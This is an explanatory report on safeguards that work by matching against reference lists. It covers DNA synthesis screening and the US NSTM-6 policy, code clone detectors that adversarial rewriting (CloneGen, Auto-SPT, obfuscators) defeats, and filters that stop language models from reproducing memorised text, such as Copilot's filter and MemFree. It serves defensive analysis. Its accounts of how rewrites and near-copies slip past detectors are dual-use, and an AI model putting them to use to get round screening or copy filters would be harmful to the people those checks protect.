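An imperfect prediction of whether a protein will work may be more useful to a screening company than to an adversary. If the software wrongly predicts that a protein will work, an adversary wastes a laboratory test, while a company only asks a customer some unnecessary questions. A company can therefore act on much weaker evidence of function than an adversary can, as long as false matches don't overwhelm its staff. The company's serious errors occur when the software fails to recognise a dangerous function.

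Other safeguards apply before anyone places an order. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biological threats, describes a tool that checks what users enter into design software. It uses a protein language model, which represents each sequence as a list of numbers that reflects its function as well as its letters. The tool checks the target, which is the molecule a new protein is meant to bind to. Developers can list known targets of concern in advance, which is easier than working out what an unfamiliar design would do. This is still similarity matching, but against a reference list of targets, and the user has less freedom to change a target than to change the protein that binds to it.

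Google DeepMind has proposed marking the designs. *SynthID Bio* (Kohli, Stutz and colleagues, 2026) introduced a family of watermarks for synthetic biology, intended for biosecurity and scientific integrity. A watermark can help trace a design to the software that produced it, even if the sequence barely resembles anything on a screening list. It can't identify designs from software that adds no watermark.

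Checks built into protein design software work only in the programs that include them. Many of these programs are open source, and the Paraphrase Project used open-source software. A DNA company, however, can screen an order regardless of which program produced the design.

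## The US policy on DNA screening of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued rules that make verified DNA screening a condition of federal funding for life sciences research. The *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, known as NSTM-6, covers synthetic DNA and RNA and the benchtop machines that make them. It will take effect in stages, and fully in October 2027.

Screening software will miss some dangerous orders and flag some harmless ones, so much of the policy concerns other safeguards. Providers question customers about their purpose and report to the authorities mostly when the software finds a match. But they also check identities and keep records for unflagged orders, which still has some value when the software misses a dangerous one.

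### What the policy requires

According to NTI, anyone who receives federal life sciences funding, directly or through another grantee, must buy only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with a tool that NIST has verified. The supplier must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A benchtop machine may run only jobs that a verified tool has authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked.

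Buyers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from federal funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to monitor what their laboratories buy.

NSTM-6 replaces the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), in which OSTP, the White House science office, had already tied screening to research funding. That framework initially called for screening in stretches of 200 nucleotides, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. It also let suppliers vouch for their own screening. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, reports that independent tests later found that some suppliers screened poorly. Staff at Sentinel Bio, which funds work on DNA screening, wrote the report.

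### Testing the tools and updating the list

Under NSTM-6, NIST will write the standards for screening tools and red-team both the tools and the suppliers, which means testing them by imitating an adversary. Testing the tools alone would not be enough, because a supplier can run a good tool and still ignore its warnings.

Existing screening tools do well on ordinary sequences. Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues sent tool developers a test set without the answers, and every tool detected more than 95% of the dangerous sequences. When the tools disagreed about a sequence, usually only one differed, because it defined a sequence of concern differently or used a different algorithm. Red-teamers can look for failures that a baseline test doesn't cover, such as failures to detect AI-redesigned proteins, if NIST keeps its tests up to date with design software.

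NIST will also maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for deciding what belongs on it. Suppliers have so far lacked a shared official list, though an industry consortium has categorised more than 1.1 million sequences, which NIST could build on. With a common list, one correction can reach every supplier. But a dangerous sequence missing from the list could pass every supplier's screening, whereas today one supplier may catch what another misses. The policy requires a review only every four years, so NIST will have to revise the list and tests much more often to fix omissions quickly and limit the damage.

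### What a sequence can't show about its buyer

A vaccine laboratory and a would-be attacker can order the same sequence, so better matching cannot tell them apart. Customer verification addresses this weakness.

In 2025, NIST ordered DNA containing fragments of viral genomes for reference materials used in diagnostic tests. The first supplier flagged the order and asked further questions, so NIST sent the same order to others. Of twelve orders, nine led to some follow-up before the supplier provided the DNA, and three went through without any. NIST gives three possible reasons for the lack of follow-up: the supplier didn't screen, its software classified the sequence as safe, or it flagged the sequence but recognised NIST as a legitimate customer. In the third case the supplier screened properly, but an outsider who saw only that the DNA had arrived could not distinguish it from a supplier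 that never screened.

Customer checks have been expensive because people do most of them by hand, looking up publications, employers and sanctions lists. IFP cites a study in which a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer, while an AI-assisted check cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate. A typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210, so a manual check costs 7% to 20% of a new customer's first order, and an AI-assisted one less than 2%. IFP also proposes a shared credential, so a researcher who uses three suppliers would be checked once instead of three times.

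Cheaper checks also let a supplier use a more sensitive matching tool, because it can afford to resolve the extra false matches. This matters more as the pieces of DNA to be screened get shorter. Verification shows who a customer is and where they work, but it is weaker evidence of what they intend, and someone with a genuine laboratory job could still misuse an order.

### Reports, records and deterrence

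If a supplier refuses a dangerous order without reporting it, the buyer can try another supplier. NSTM-6 therefore requires verified screening tools to report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. It also requires suppliers to report concerns they can't resolve.

A simple model shows how much difference reports could make. Suppose a share c of suppliers screen, each of them catches a dangerous order with probability s, and the buyer can't tell which suppliers screen. Any one order is then caught with probability k = cs. After a caught order, the buyer gives up or the authorities step in with probability r, and otherwise the buyer tries again. Each attempt ends in success with probability 1 − k or in a permanent stop with probability kr. Anything else only leads to another attempt, so the chance of eventual success is

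(1 − k) / (1 − k + kr).

The table uses invented values, with s at 90%.

| Suppliers that screen | Success if a refusal has no consequences | Success if half of refusals end the attempt | Success if 90% of refusals end the attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 90% | 84% |
| 50% | 100% | 71% | 58% |
| 80% | 100% | 44% | 30% |
| 100% | 100% | 18% | 11% |

Screening only delays a persistent buyer unless there are consequences, in which case each additional supplier that screens adds more protection than the last. IFP found the same pattern in a more detailed model, where raising coverage from 10% to 20% achieved almost nothing and the benefit rose quickly after 50–60%. IFP recommends a target of 80%.

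However, reports can't make up for a matcher that fails. If the software caught only 20% of redesigned sequences, a buyer would still succeed 89% of the time, even if every supplier screened orders and half of all refusals ended the attempt. This estimate also favors the defender by treating attempts as independent, since a sequence that one tool misses may well get past others that use the same list.

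Records are more useful in that case because they exist whether or not the software flagged anything. Investigators could trace an order years later, and a supplier that had stored the sequences could recheck old orders after a software update. *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, an open letter from June 2026, argues that "awareness of traceability itself deters misuse". That is plausible for people who fear being caught, but someone who doesn't expect to survive an attack, or doesn't care about prison, has much less reason to worry about a record.

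Records could also reveal a pattern across orders that look harmless individually, but only if somebody can see them together. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology criticised the 50-nucleotide minimum partly because each supplier sees only its own share of a customer's orders, according to 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of coverage in *Science*. IFP says that work has begun on an industry clearinghouse to connect such orders, but that much remains to be done.

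### Keeping suppliers' practices uncertain

The percentages in the table depend on the buyer not knowing which suppliers screen. A buyer who could identify a supplier that doesn't screen would order from that supplier. IFP therefore wants policies to preserve "strategic ambiguity", meaning enough uncertainty that an outsider can't easily find a supplier likely to fill a dangerous order.

IFP's example is LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that let US police track stolen cars. Thieves couldn't tell which cars had one, and IFP reports that thefts fell sharply in cities where fewer than 2% of cars had the transmitter. The comparison makes partial coverage look more effective than it is for DNA. At 2% coverage, a thief who steals 50 cars has about a 64% chance of taking at least one with a transmitter (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), while someone buying DNA for an attack may need only one successful order. IFP's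 model accordingly requires far more than 2% coverage.

Certification makes it harder to keep attackers uncertain about which suppliers screen. Federally funded researchers have to know which suppliers they may use, and IFP warns that a public list of suppliers that screen shows an attacker which ones to avoid. Suppliers missing from the list might still screen, but the list narrows the attacker's search. A law that applied to every supplier in the country would mostly solve this problem, because an attacker would have to assume that any of them might screen.

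Secrecy also makes it harder to judge how well screening works. IFP says several unpublished studies confirm that screening across the industry is inadequate, and that the results remain private partly to preserve ambiguity. Its authors worked on one of these studies and reviewed two others, but most readers can't check the evidence. Publishing the standards and the industry-wide results while keeping each supplier's results private would be a sensible compromise. NIST already does roughly this with its monthly tests, for which it receives anonymised results and publishes medians.

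### Marking AI designs at their source

Watermarks such as Google DeepMind's SynthID Bio could identify which software a design came from, which neither the customer's identity nor the sequence comparison reveals.

Statistical watermarks generally use choices that hardly affect the result. At many positions in a protein, two amino acids might work about equally well. A secret key marks one of them as preferred, and the design program chooses it more often than chance would. Anyone with the key can then count the preferred choices. With 100 such positions, an unmarked protein would have the preferred amino acid at about 50, while a protein from a program that favoured it 80% of the time would have it at about 80. The probability of an unmarked protein reaching 80 by chance is less than one in a billion.

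A longer reference list doesn't make this test less reliable, but the test does need enough positions. A 50-nucleotide piece has only 16 amino acids. Even if all of them offered a free choice and matched the key, an unmarked piece would match by chance about once in 65,000 cases.

A watermark doesn't indicate whether a design is harmful, and most marked designs will be harmless. It would mainly help in following up a suspicious order, because a supplier or investigator could ask the software's developer about the design's origin. A missing watermark isn't evidence that a sequence is safe, because natural sequences don't have one and neither do designs from software whose developers don't take part.

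### Buyers outside the policy

Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals don't have to follow NSTM-6. This is a serious gap, because federally funded researchers already work under institutional oversight and are probably not the buyers who most need checking. The policy therefore protects the public largely by influencing suppliers, which may find it simpler to screen every customer than to run two systems.

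There is some evidence for this effect. IFP spoke to a German supplier that adopted a premium screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants under the 2024 framework. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that access to the US market could spread screening abroad without an international agreement. But a supplier with only private customers gains little from certification and can undercut competitors that pay for screening.

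The policy also leaves a gap for benchtop machines already in use. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told *Science* that it covers only new machines and encourages, but does not require, manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs. Machines sold before the rules take effect could therefore remain in laboratories for years.

NIST's duties are "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening, but noted that NIST has much to do in a short time and may not get the money. A shortage would especially damage red-teaming and updates, the parts of the policy that deal most directly with evasion. Suppliers could then still meet every formal requirement with tools that no longer recognise what current design software produces.

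A future administration can also revise the policy. An executive order of May 2025 directed agencies to revise or replace the 2024 framework when it was barely a year old, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

Congress could close several of these gaps, and NTI wants it to combine two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House. The Senate bill appears to be the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, from Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* says that act would require every supplier that sells to US customers to screen orders, backed by audits and adversarial tests.

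NTI's combined bill would cover all suppliers, resellers and benchtop manufacturers, regardless of who funds the buyer. The Commerce Department would have to issue binding rules within a year and review them every two years, and NIST would have authority to test screening tools against AI-designed sequences. A law would be harder to undo than an executive policy and would apply to private buyers. It would solve the funding problem only if Congress also provided money for the tests.

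The proposal has unusually broad support. According to FAI (2026), a think tank that helped organise the June open letter, the signatories include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and leaders of US DNA manufacturers. They urged Congress to act during the current session. Bills not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and the new Congress would have to reintroduce them.

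### Screening rules in other countries

The EU has included DNA screening in its proposed Biotech Act, an otherwise largely deregulatory package, and the UK government has named mandatory screening a priority. IFP described both efforts in June 2026 and cited an estimate that mandatory screening in the UK would return £3.50 for every £1 spent. Nearly all of that benefit comes from pandemics that screening might prevent, so the estimate depends heavily on the likelihood of an attack that causes one.

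National rules matter because the industry is spread across several countries. IFP counts about 200 suppliers of gene-length DNA worldwide, with 25% in the United States, 11% in the EU and 33% in China. Even if every US and EU supplier screened, that would cover 36% of suppliers, less than half of IFP's 80% target. Adding every Chinese supplier would raise the share to 69%.

In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) of Sentinel Bio called NSTM-6 a big step the day after its release, but warned that technical advances could make screening less robust than they had hoped. They are starting a programme on other points of control, including contract laboratories and collections of live pathogens, where a safeguard doesn't have to recognise a dangerous sequence.

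## Code clone detection when programs are rewritten

Code clone detection is the search for pieces of code that copy or closely resemble one another. Pinku, Mondal and Roy (2024) report in *On the Use of Deep Learning Models for Semantic Clone Detection* that clones make up around 9% to 17% of many software systems. Most of these copies are innocent. A developer who fixes a bug in one copy can use a clone detector to find the others.

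Code clone detectors also work as safety controls when they compare new code with a reference list. Universities use them to find plagiarised coursework, and companies use them to find licence violations. Security teams use them to look for copies of functions with known vulnerabilities and new variants of known malware. Some AI coding assistants filter their own suggestions in a similar way.

Only some of these uses involve an adversary. A company that copies a vulnerable function usually doesn't know about the flaw, so it has no reason to disguise the copy. Plagiarists and malware authors do have a reason, and Zhang and Li's *Find Me if You Can* treats clone detection as a contest in which the plagiarist keeps modifying code to fool the detector.

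Detectors that do well on standard collections of code often fail on rewritten code. Retraining them on such code helps, but mostly against the kinds of rewriting in the training data.

### Four types of clone

Researchers sort clones into four types. This Python function adds up a list of numbers:

```
def total(numbers):
    result = 0
    for n in numbers:
        result = result + n
    return result
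```

A type 1 clone differs only in layout and comments. A type 2 clone can also have different names, data types or fixed values:

```
def add_up(prices):
    s = 0
    for p in prices:
        s = s + p
    return s
```

In a type 3 clone, somebody has also added, removed or changed statements:

```
def add_up(prices):
    s = 0
    for p in prices:
        s = s + p
    print("Finished")
    return s
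```

A type 4 clone does the same job in a different way. This one adds the first price to the total of the rest, and calls itself on a shorter and shorter list until nothing is left:

```
def add_up(prices):
    if not prices:
        return 0
    return prices[0] + add_up(prices[1:])
```

The functions do only approximately the same job. Given 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the first returns 0.6000000000000001 and the last returns 0.6, because computers round fractions and the two functions add the numbers in a different order. With Python's usual settings, the last function also crashes on a list of several thousand numbers.

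Whether a type 4 clone should count as a match depends on the purpose. Students who solve the same exercise correctly may well produce type 4 clones independently, so a detector that perfectly recognised equal behaviour would flag most of the class. A malware analyst, however, cares about what the code does, not who wrote it. In a search for a known vulnerability, the repaired function may differ from the vulnerable one by a single line, and a detector that ignores such small changes will keep flagging the function after it has been fixed.

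### What detectors compare

| Basis of comparison | What the detector works from | Changes it ignores by design |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Lines or blocks of cleaned-up code | Spacing and comments |
| Tokens | The sequence of names, numbers and symbols | Layout, and also names if the tool replaces them with placeholders |
| Syntax trees | How expressions and statements fit inside one another | Layout, and small structural differences if the threshold allows them |
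| Dependence graphs | Which statements use the results of others, and which conditions control them | The order of unrelated statements |
| Learned embeddings | Lists of numbers that a neural network computes from the code | Whatever the network learned to ignore in training |

A token-based tool that uses placeholders treats the first two functions above as identical. The third has only one extra statement, so it still matches if the threshold is loose enough. The fourth shares few tokens and little tree structure with the others, and its dependence graph also differs because it has no loop. Researchers turned to neural networks mainly to detect clones like the fourth.

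The builder of a traditional clone detector decides which differences it ignores, but a neural network may miss a clone just because names have changed. Xu, Deng and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection*. CodeBERT, a network trained on both code and ordinary language, correctly matched one program with all 21 of its clones in the test. After the researchers changed 15 names in that program, CodeBERT matched it with none of them.

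### Why no algorithm can always be right

A perfect detector of type 4 clones cannot exist. *Auto-SPT* (Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2025) traces this to a 1953 paper in which Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide questions about program behaviour in general.

No algorithm can always tell whether two programs behave alike. Suppose one could, and call it E. Take any program P, and write a new function that runs P, discards the result, and then adds up a list of numbers as `total` does. If P finishes, the new function does the same as `total`. If P runs forever, the new function never returns. Comparing the two functions with E would therefore reveal whether P finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program. If one could, someone could write a program that uses it to predict whether the program itself will finish, and then does the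 opposite.

The proof rules out an algorithm that is right about every pair of programs. A tool can still be right about most of the pairs it checks, since people who copy code often change very little, and it can leave difficult cases to a human reviewer. The proof guarantees that every detector makes mistakes somewhere, but only experiments can show how hard it is for an adversary to find them.

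### Unfamiliar code

Learned detectors can fail even when nobody is trying to fool them. Pinku and colleagues trained three of them on BigCloneBench, a large collection of Java functions from real projects, and measured their F1 scores. F1 combines precision P, the share of flagged pairs that really are clones, with recall R, the share of clones that the detector flags:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

All three networks scored about 94% or 95% on BigCloneBench. Pinku and colleagues then tested them on SemanticCloneBench, which pairs answers to the same question on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help one another. The scores fell to 49%, 56% and 68%.

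About half the pairs in the second collection were clones, so a detector that flagged every pair would have a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 67%. Only one of the three networks beat that, by one point. The networks scored between 84% and 89% when Pinku and colleagues trained them on the second collection instead, so they could learn to recognise such clones but had not learned to from BigCloneBench.

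### Deliberately rewritten code

CloneGen, a framework developed between 2021 and 2023, provided early evidence on deliberate rewriting. It rewrites programs without changing their behaviour and searches for versions that escape detection. *Challenging Machine Learning-Based Clone Detectors via Semantic-Preserving Code Transformations* used it against three learned and four traditional detectors, and the learned ones failed to recognise many of the clones. Retraining the learned detectors on CloneGen's output made them more robust and accurate.

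*Are our clone detectors good enough?* (2023) used six existing obfuscators, programs that make code hard to read while keeping it working. Software companies use them to protect their products. Earlier studies had mostly compared a program with its own obfuscated version, but a real copier may well adapt the code before disguising it. This study therefore took pairs of clones and obfuscated one member of each. With some unrelated pairs added, this produced 524,148 comparisons for nine detectors.

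Detection rates fell by 21% to 100% on average, depending on the detector and clone type, with a few exceptions. Simple changes could reduce detection as much as elaborate ones. Renaming alone reduced it by an average of 51% for traditional tools and 42% for learned ones. For CCAligner, a traditional tool that replaces names with symbols before comparing code, the drop was only 11%.

Obfuscation also made some learned detectors flag unrelated code. ASTNN, a network that works from syntax trees, wrongly matched 6 of 1,488 unrelated pairs before one obfuscator renamed identifiers and 130 afterwards. At those rates, if one student in a class of 200 used that obfuscator, ASTNN would be expected to falsely match the student's work with that of about 17 classmates, up from about 1. The traditional tools produced no extra false matches. Disguising one of two unrelated programs rarely makes their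 text more alike, but it can produce code unlike any in a network's training data, and the network may then miss real matches or report false ones.

In the largest recent comparison, Xu and colleagues tested 14 detectors against a combination of 51 kinds of small rewrite. Ten were specialised tools based on tokens, trees or graphs. Across three collections of code, these tools had an F1 above 90% before the rewrites in 25 cases, and in 21 of those they lost at least 10 percentage points. CodeBERT's F1 fell from 94% to 20% on solutions from Google's Code Jam programming contests. The rewriting software did not use the detectors' output, so these losses occurred without any search for a particular detector's weaknesses.

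A high score on the original code did little to predict which detectors would still score well after the code was rewritten. On a collection of C programs, CodeBERT initially scored 99.7% and xASTNN, a tree-based detector, scored 99.3%. After the programs were rewritten, CodeBERT's score fell to 53%, while xASTNN's fell only to 90%.

Loosening the threshold would not have made most of the detectors work well on the Code Jam programs. Xu and colleagues measured how often a random clone pair scored higher than a random unrelated pair, which would happen half the time if the scores were meaningless. For seven of the eight specialised detectors with available scores, it happened between 37% and 57% of the time. Even with the best possible threshold, chosen using the correct answers, these seven had an F1 of 33% to 35%. The study's error rates imply that about a fifth of the pairs were clones,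 so a detector that flagged every pair would have done about as well.

The other four detectors were general-purpose AI models used to detect whether two pieces of code perform a similar task. On the Code Jam programs, they lost at most 41 points, while every specialised tool lost at least 52. The best of the four, Jev, fell only from 99.8% to 91.4%. On BigCloneBench, however, three of the four scored between 30% and 40% even before rewriting. None of the four was a current flagship model, so a stronger one might do better.

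Cost limits the use of such models. Ten thousand functions form about 50 million pairs, too many for most users to check one at a time with a large model. A cheaper detector could pick out likely pairs first, but the model would never check clones that the detector missed, a weakness that Apple's second hash shared.

### How far retraining carries over

CloneGen showed that retraining helps. Auto-SPT, which Google researchers described in December 2025, is meant to produce much more varied training material. It uses a large language model to invent new ways to rewrite code without changing its behaviour, and to write the software that applies them.

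Hooda and colleagues treat the search for a hard example as an optimisation problem. Let M(x, x′) be the detector's estimate, from 0 to 1, that program x′ is a clone of x. Let A(x, x′) equal 1 if both programs pass the same tests. The hardest variant is the x′ that

maximises 1 − M(x, x′), subject to A(x, x′) = 1.

The distance 1 − M should be 0 for a true clone, so the search looks for the rewritten program that has the largest distance and still passes the tests.

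The table gives the average distance the search reached for four learned detectors. The middle column shows results for AI-written versions of four familiar kinds of change, such as renaming, and the last column shows results for 20 new kinds that the AI invented.

| Detector | Four familiar kinds, earlier versions | Four familiar kinds, 20 AI-written versions | 20 new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
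| GraphCodeBERT | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.72 |
| EmbeddingGemma | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Snowflake Arctic Embed | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.93 |

The last two columns are both based on 20 pieces of rewriting software, so the difference between them comes from the variety of the changes, not their number. A detector can handle many versions of a familiar change fairly well and still fail on an unfamiliar one.

Hooda and colleagues then retrained CodeBERT on programs rewritten in the four familiar ways. Training on the earlier versions of these changes helped most against those same versions, and only a little against the AI-written ones. Training on the harder, AI-written versions helped against both, but only slightly against the 20 new kinds of change.

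The experiment did not include training on the 20 new kinds of rewriting. Such training would presumably help against those 20, but it matters more whether it would also help against a twenty-first. Xu and colleagues recommend that future studies reserve some kinds of rewriting for the test and leave them out of training. Until someone does this with a large and varied set, a high score after retraining is mainly evidence about changes the defender already knew of.

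Pinku and colleagues tested C4, a network trained to match programs written in different languages. Such programs share little text, so the network can't rely on it. C4's results varied by less than 1% when the researchers applied 15 kinds of small edit to a collection of Stack Overflow code. But its F1 on the unedited code was only 66%, about what it would have scored by flagging every pair. When they trained it on that collection, it reached 96%, the best result of any network they tried. Stability in a detector that scores 66% is weak evidence for training on more varied pairs, though that may well be the right approach.

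For changes such as renaming, removing the differences before comparison is more dependable than retraining, because a tool that replaces every name with a placeholder is unaffected by unfamiliar names. The 2023 obfuscation study also cites earlier work in which compiling and then decompiling programs improved clone detection. This probably works because compilation removes many differences of style. Neither method helps much with type 4 clones, which have no standard form to convert them to.

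### Checking that a rewritten program works

In these studies, researchers could check the rewritten programs automatically. In the obfuscation study, 99% of 10,132 obfuscated projects still ran normally. Xu and colleagues ran the original and rewritten versions of 1,165 programs on a total of 5,282 inputs and found no difference in behaviour.

Quick tests also make unreliable rewriting methods usable. One of Auto-SPT's 20 new kinds of change worked on only 11 of 1,000 programs, and the most widely usable worked on 840. Yet at least nine worked on every program, and testing filtered out the failures. If a method succeeds once in a hundred attempts and each test takes a second, the first success takes less than two minutes on average. Failed attempts therefore hinder someone evading clone detection far less than someone evading DNA screening, where each test can require a laboratory.

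Two programs can pass the same tests and still behave differently on other inputs. The self-calling `add_up` function would pass every test with a short list but crash on a long one. However, an adversary seldom needs proof that two programs always behave alike. A plagiarist needs a program that passes the tests for the assignment, and a malware author needs one that works on the intended targets.

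Defenders can run programs too, but they often lack the code or the knowledge of inputs they need. Xu and colleagues could not run the BigCloneBench functions because the surrounding code was missing. A malware analyst may have the whole program but not know which inputs trigger the harmful behaviour, while the malware's author knows exactly what to test.

AI can rewrite large amounts of code when it can check its own work. In 2026, hobbyists used it to reconstruct the source code of commercial video games from the finished programs, a process called decompilation. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) describes this as historically a "brutally difficult, time consuming task" that AI now does easily. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* attributes the speed partly to having the original program to check each attempt against.

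*500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes three months of work on a popular first-person shooter, done with AI agents and help from other hobbyists. The title refers to the amount of text the agents processed, so the work was cheap only compared with the human effort it replaced. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identifies the game as *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* (2009) and reports that 83% of its functions now match the original byte for byte.

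The hobbyists' work is only indirect evidence about evasion, because they wanted to reproduce the original exactly, while someone evading a clone detector wants code that looks different. A detector that compared compiled programs would easily recognise the 83% of functions that match. But someone who wanted to hide the copying could have the agents keep rewriting the code, and test how the game behaves instead of comparing its bytes.

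## Filters that stop AI models from reproducing known text and code

Language models sometimes reproduce text and code from their training data. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) loosely defines memorisation as a model giving unusually high probability to particular sequences from that data. Models may reproduce existing text even when the user doesn't want a copy. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) examined answers to ordinary requests. In the most extreme cases, nearly all of an answer already existed online, often in pieces from several sources.

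An output filter can compare what a model writes with a reference list of known text and block every exact copy. Near-copies still get through, often without anyone trying to produce them. A filter that matches loosely enough to stop them may also block text that merely covers the same subject.

### Matching runs of words

Copying even one page of a book can cause trouble, so comparing whole documents isn't enough. The filter's builder cuts each listed text into overlapping runs of n consecutive words or characters, and the filter checks every run in the new text against them. A 1,000-word text contains 991 ten-word runs. The builder has to choose an n large enough to avoid blocking common phrases but small enough to catch copies with only a few scattered changes.

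A Bloom filter keeps the list small and the lookup fast. It is a long row of bits that all start at 0. To add a run, the builder puts it through several hash functions, each of which gives a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To check a new run, the filter calculates its positions in the same way and flags the run as probably listed if all of those bits are 1. It never misses a listed run, but it occasionally flags an unlisted one because other runs have set the same bits.

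A filter with ten bits per listed run and seven hash functions gives a false match for about 0.8% of unlisted runs. Storing a run of ten words as plain text would take nearly 500 bits. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) describes a filter of this type built for 800 gigabytes of training data, using runs of ten tokens (words or parts of words). It took up 40.5 gigabytes with every run included, or 1.6 gigabytes without the rarely repeated ones.

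At a false-match rate of 0.8% per run, an answer with 500 runs would get about four false matches. Builders can lower the rate by using more bits, or they can have the filter act only when several consecutive runs match.

The filter protects only what someone has listed, however fast the lookup is. *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (2026) makes this point about blocklists in general. *Exploring Memorization and Copyright Violation in Frontier LLMs* (2024) found signs that OpenAI was blocking word-for-word copies of some New York Times articles but not others.

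### GitHub Copilot's filter

GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant that suggests code, has had an optional filter since June 2022. According to GitHub's *Preview* (2022), the filter originally blocked suggestions of 150 or more characters that matched public code, ignoring spaces and line breaks.

The current filter compares each suggestion and the surrounding code against an index of all public repositories on GitHub. It still compares about 150 characters. If the user chooses "Block", GitHub withholds any suggestion with "a match, or a near match", but doesn't specify how near a match must be. If the user chooses "Allow", Copilot can show where the matching code comes from and any licence it found.

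GitHub says matches typically occur in less than 1% of suggestions. The company refreshes the index every few months, so the filter can miss recent code. The filter also doesn't search private repositories or code published outside GitHub.

Block mode also doesn't work in every product. GitHub's Copilot coding agent, which carries out programming tasks in the background, only highlights matching code in its logs, even for users who have chosen Block (*Copilot coding agent supports code referencing*, 2026). This is a weaker safeguard because it only helps if someone reads the logs.

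The filter also has a legal purpose. According to Microsoft's *Explore contractual protections in GitHub Copilot and disabling matching public code*, GitHub takes legal responsibility for Copilot's suggestions to business customers only if they have set the filter to Block. A customer who does this can still receive matching code from the agent.

Few Copilot users have a reason to evade the filter, since anyone who wants public code can copy it from GitHub. The filter mainly has to catch accidental copies, which should be much easier than stopping an adversary.

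### Near-copies without an adversary

Ippolito and colleagues found that Copilot's 2022 filter let through copies with trivial differences, even when they weren't trying to evade it. GitHub now says the filter blocks near matches, so the finding is weak evidence about the current version.

To study the problem more systematically, the researchers built a filter called MemFree, which works while the model is writing. A language model chooses one token at a time. Whenever its next choice would complete a listed run of tokens, MemFree rules out that token and the model picks another, so no listed run can appear in the output. The tested version listed only runs that occurred at least ten times in the training data, so it could still let through exact copies of rarer text.

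MemFree made the output much less similar to the training data, but some of it was still recognisably copied. When the filter blocks a token, the previous nine stay in place, and the model often outputs a close substitute and continues the memorised passage. Changing one token in every ten is enough to pass the filter, so up to 90% of the passage can survive even when every lookup works correctly.

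When a filter blocks a known text, the most probable text it still permits is often a slight variation on the original. The model can therefore get past the filter by generating text as usual, whereas an adversary attacking an image hash has to search for a change that breaks the match.

Exact matching also underestimates how much models memorise. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) took 100-token passages from training data and calculated how likely a model was to continue the first half with the second. They counted a passage as extractable if the probability was at least 0.1%. For OLMo 2 32B, an open model, 1.42% of Wikipedia passages were extractable word for word. The share rose to at least 2.57% when they allowed up to five token edits, so exact matching missed about 45% of the extractable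 passages.

Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 2 on *The Great Gatsby*. The number of passages that became extractable only when the researchers allowed small edits rose from 76 for the model with 7 billion parameters to 1,606 for the one with 70 billion. These edits typically included changes to punctuation and spacing.

A filter that matches short runs of tokens would catch many of these near-copies. Four edits split a 50-token passage into at most five unchanged pieces that total at least 46 tokens, so at least one piece has ten or more tokens. A filter that lists every ten-token run would therefore catch any copy of the passage with up to four edits. A filter that requires a much longer match could miss a copy with a single edit in the middle.

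Code can also do the same thing as the original while sharing little of its text, as in a type 4 clone. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent run original functions and model-written versions on the same inputs, usually ten. They counted two functions as equivalent if at least 80% of the results matched. To exclude solutions that a model could have found independently, they also required that a similar model without the same exposure to the code fail to produce an equivalent function.

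Between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions passed the execution tests but looked different enough for a text comparison to miss them. The text comparison missed more than 90% of the functions those tests flagged. The researchers had chosen functions with meaningful logic, such as business rules, that an owner might want to protect.

Running the code takes two to five minutes per function on average, which is far too slow to filter suggestions. An AI judge that only read the code found 68% of the equivalent functions, with a false match rate of 1%. That may be good enough to audit one pair at a time. If a filter compared each suggestion with a million listed functions, a 1% false match rate would produce about 10,000 false matches per suggestion.

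### Looking up a model's past outputs

Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, used matching by meaning for a different task, recognising a model's text after somebody had paraphrased it. The provider stores everything its model writes. Anyone with permission can then submit a text, such as a student's essay. The system finds the most similar stored output and flags the text if the similarity score is above a threshold.

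Krishna and colleagues set the system's threshold so that 1% of human-written texts gave a false match. With 15 million stored outputs, the system recognised 97.3% of paraphrased texts in a collection based on books and 80.4% in one based on Wikipedia. In a smaller test on answers to questions, it recognised 97.8% of the most heavily paraphrased texts from one model, while a watermark identified 55.8%.

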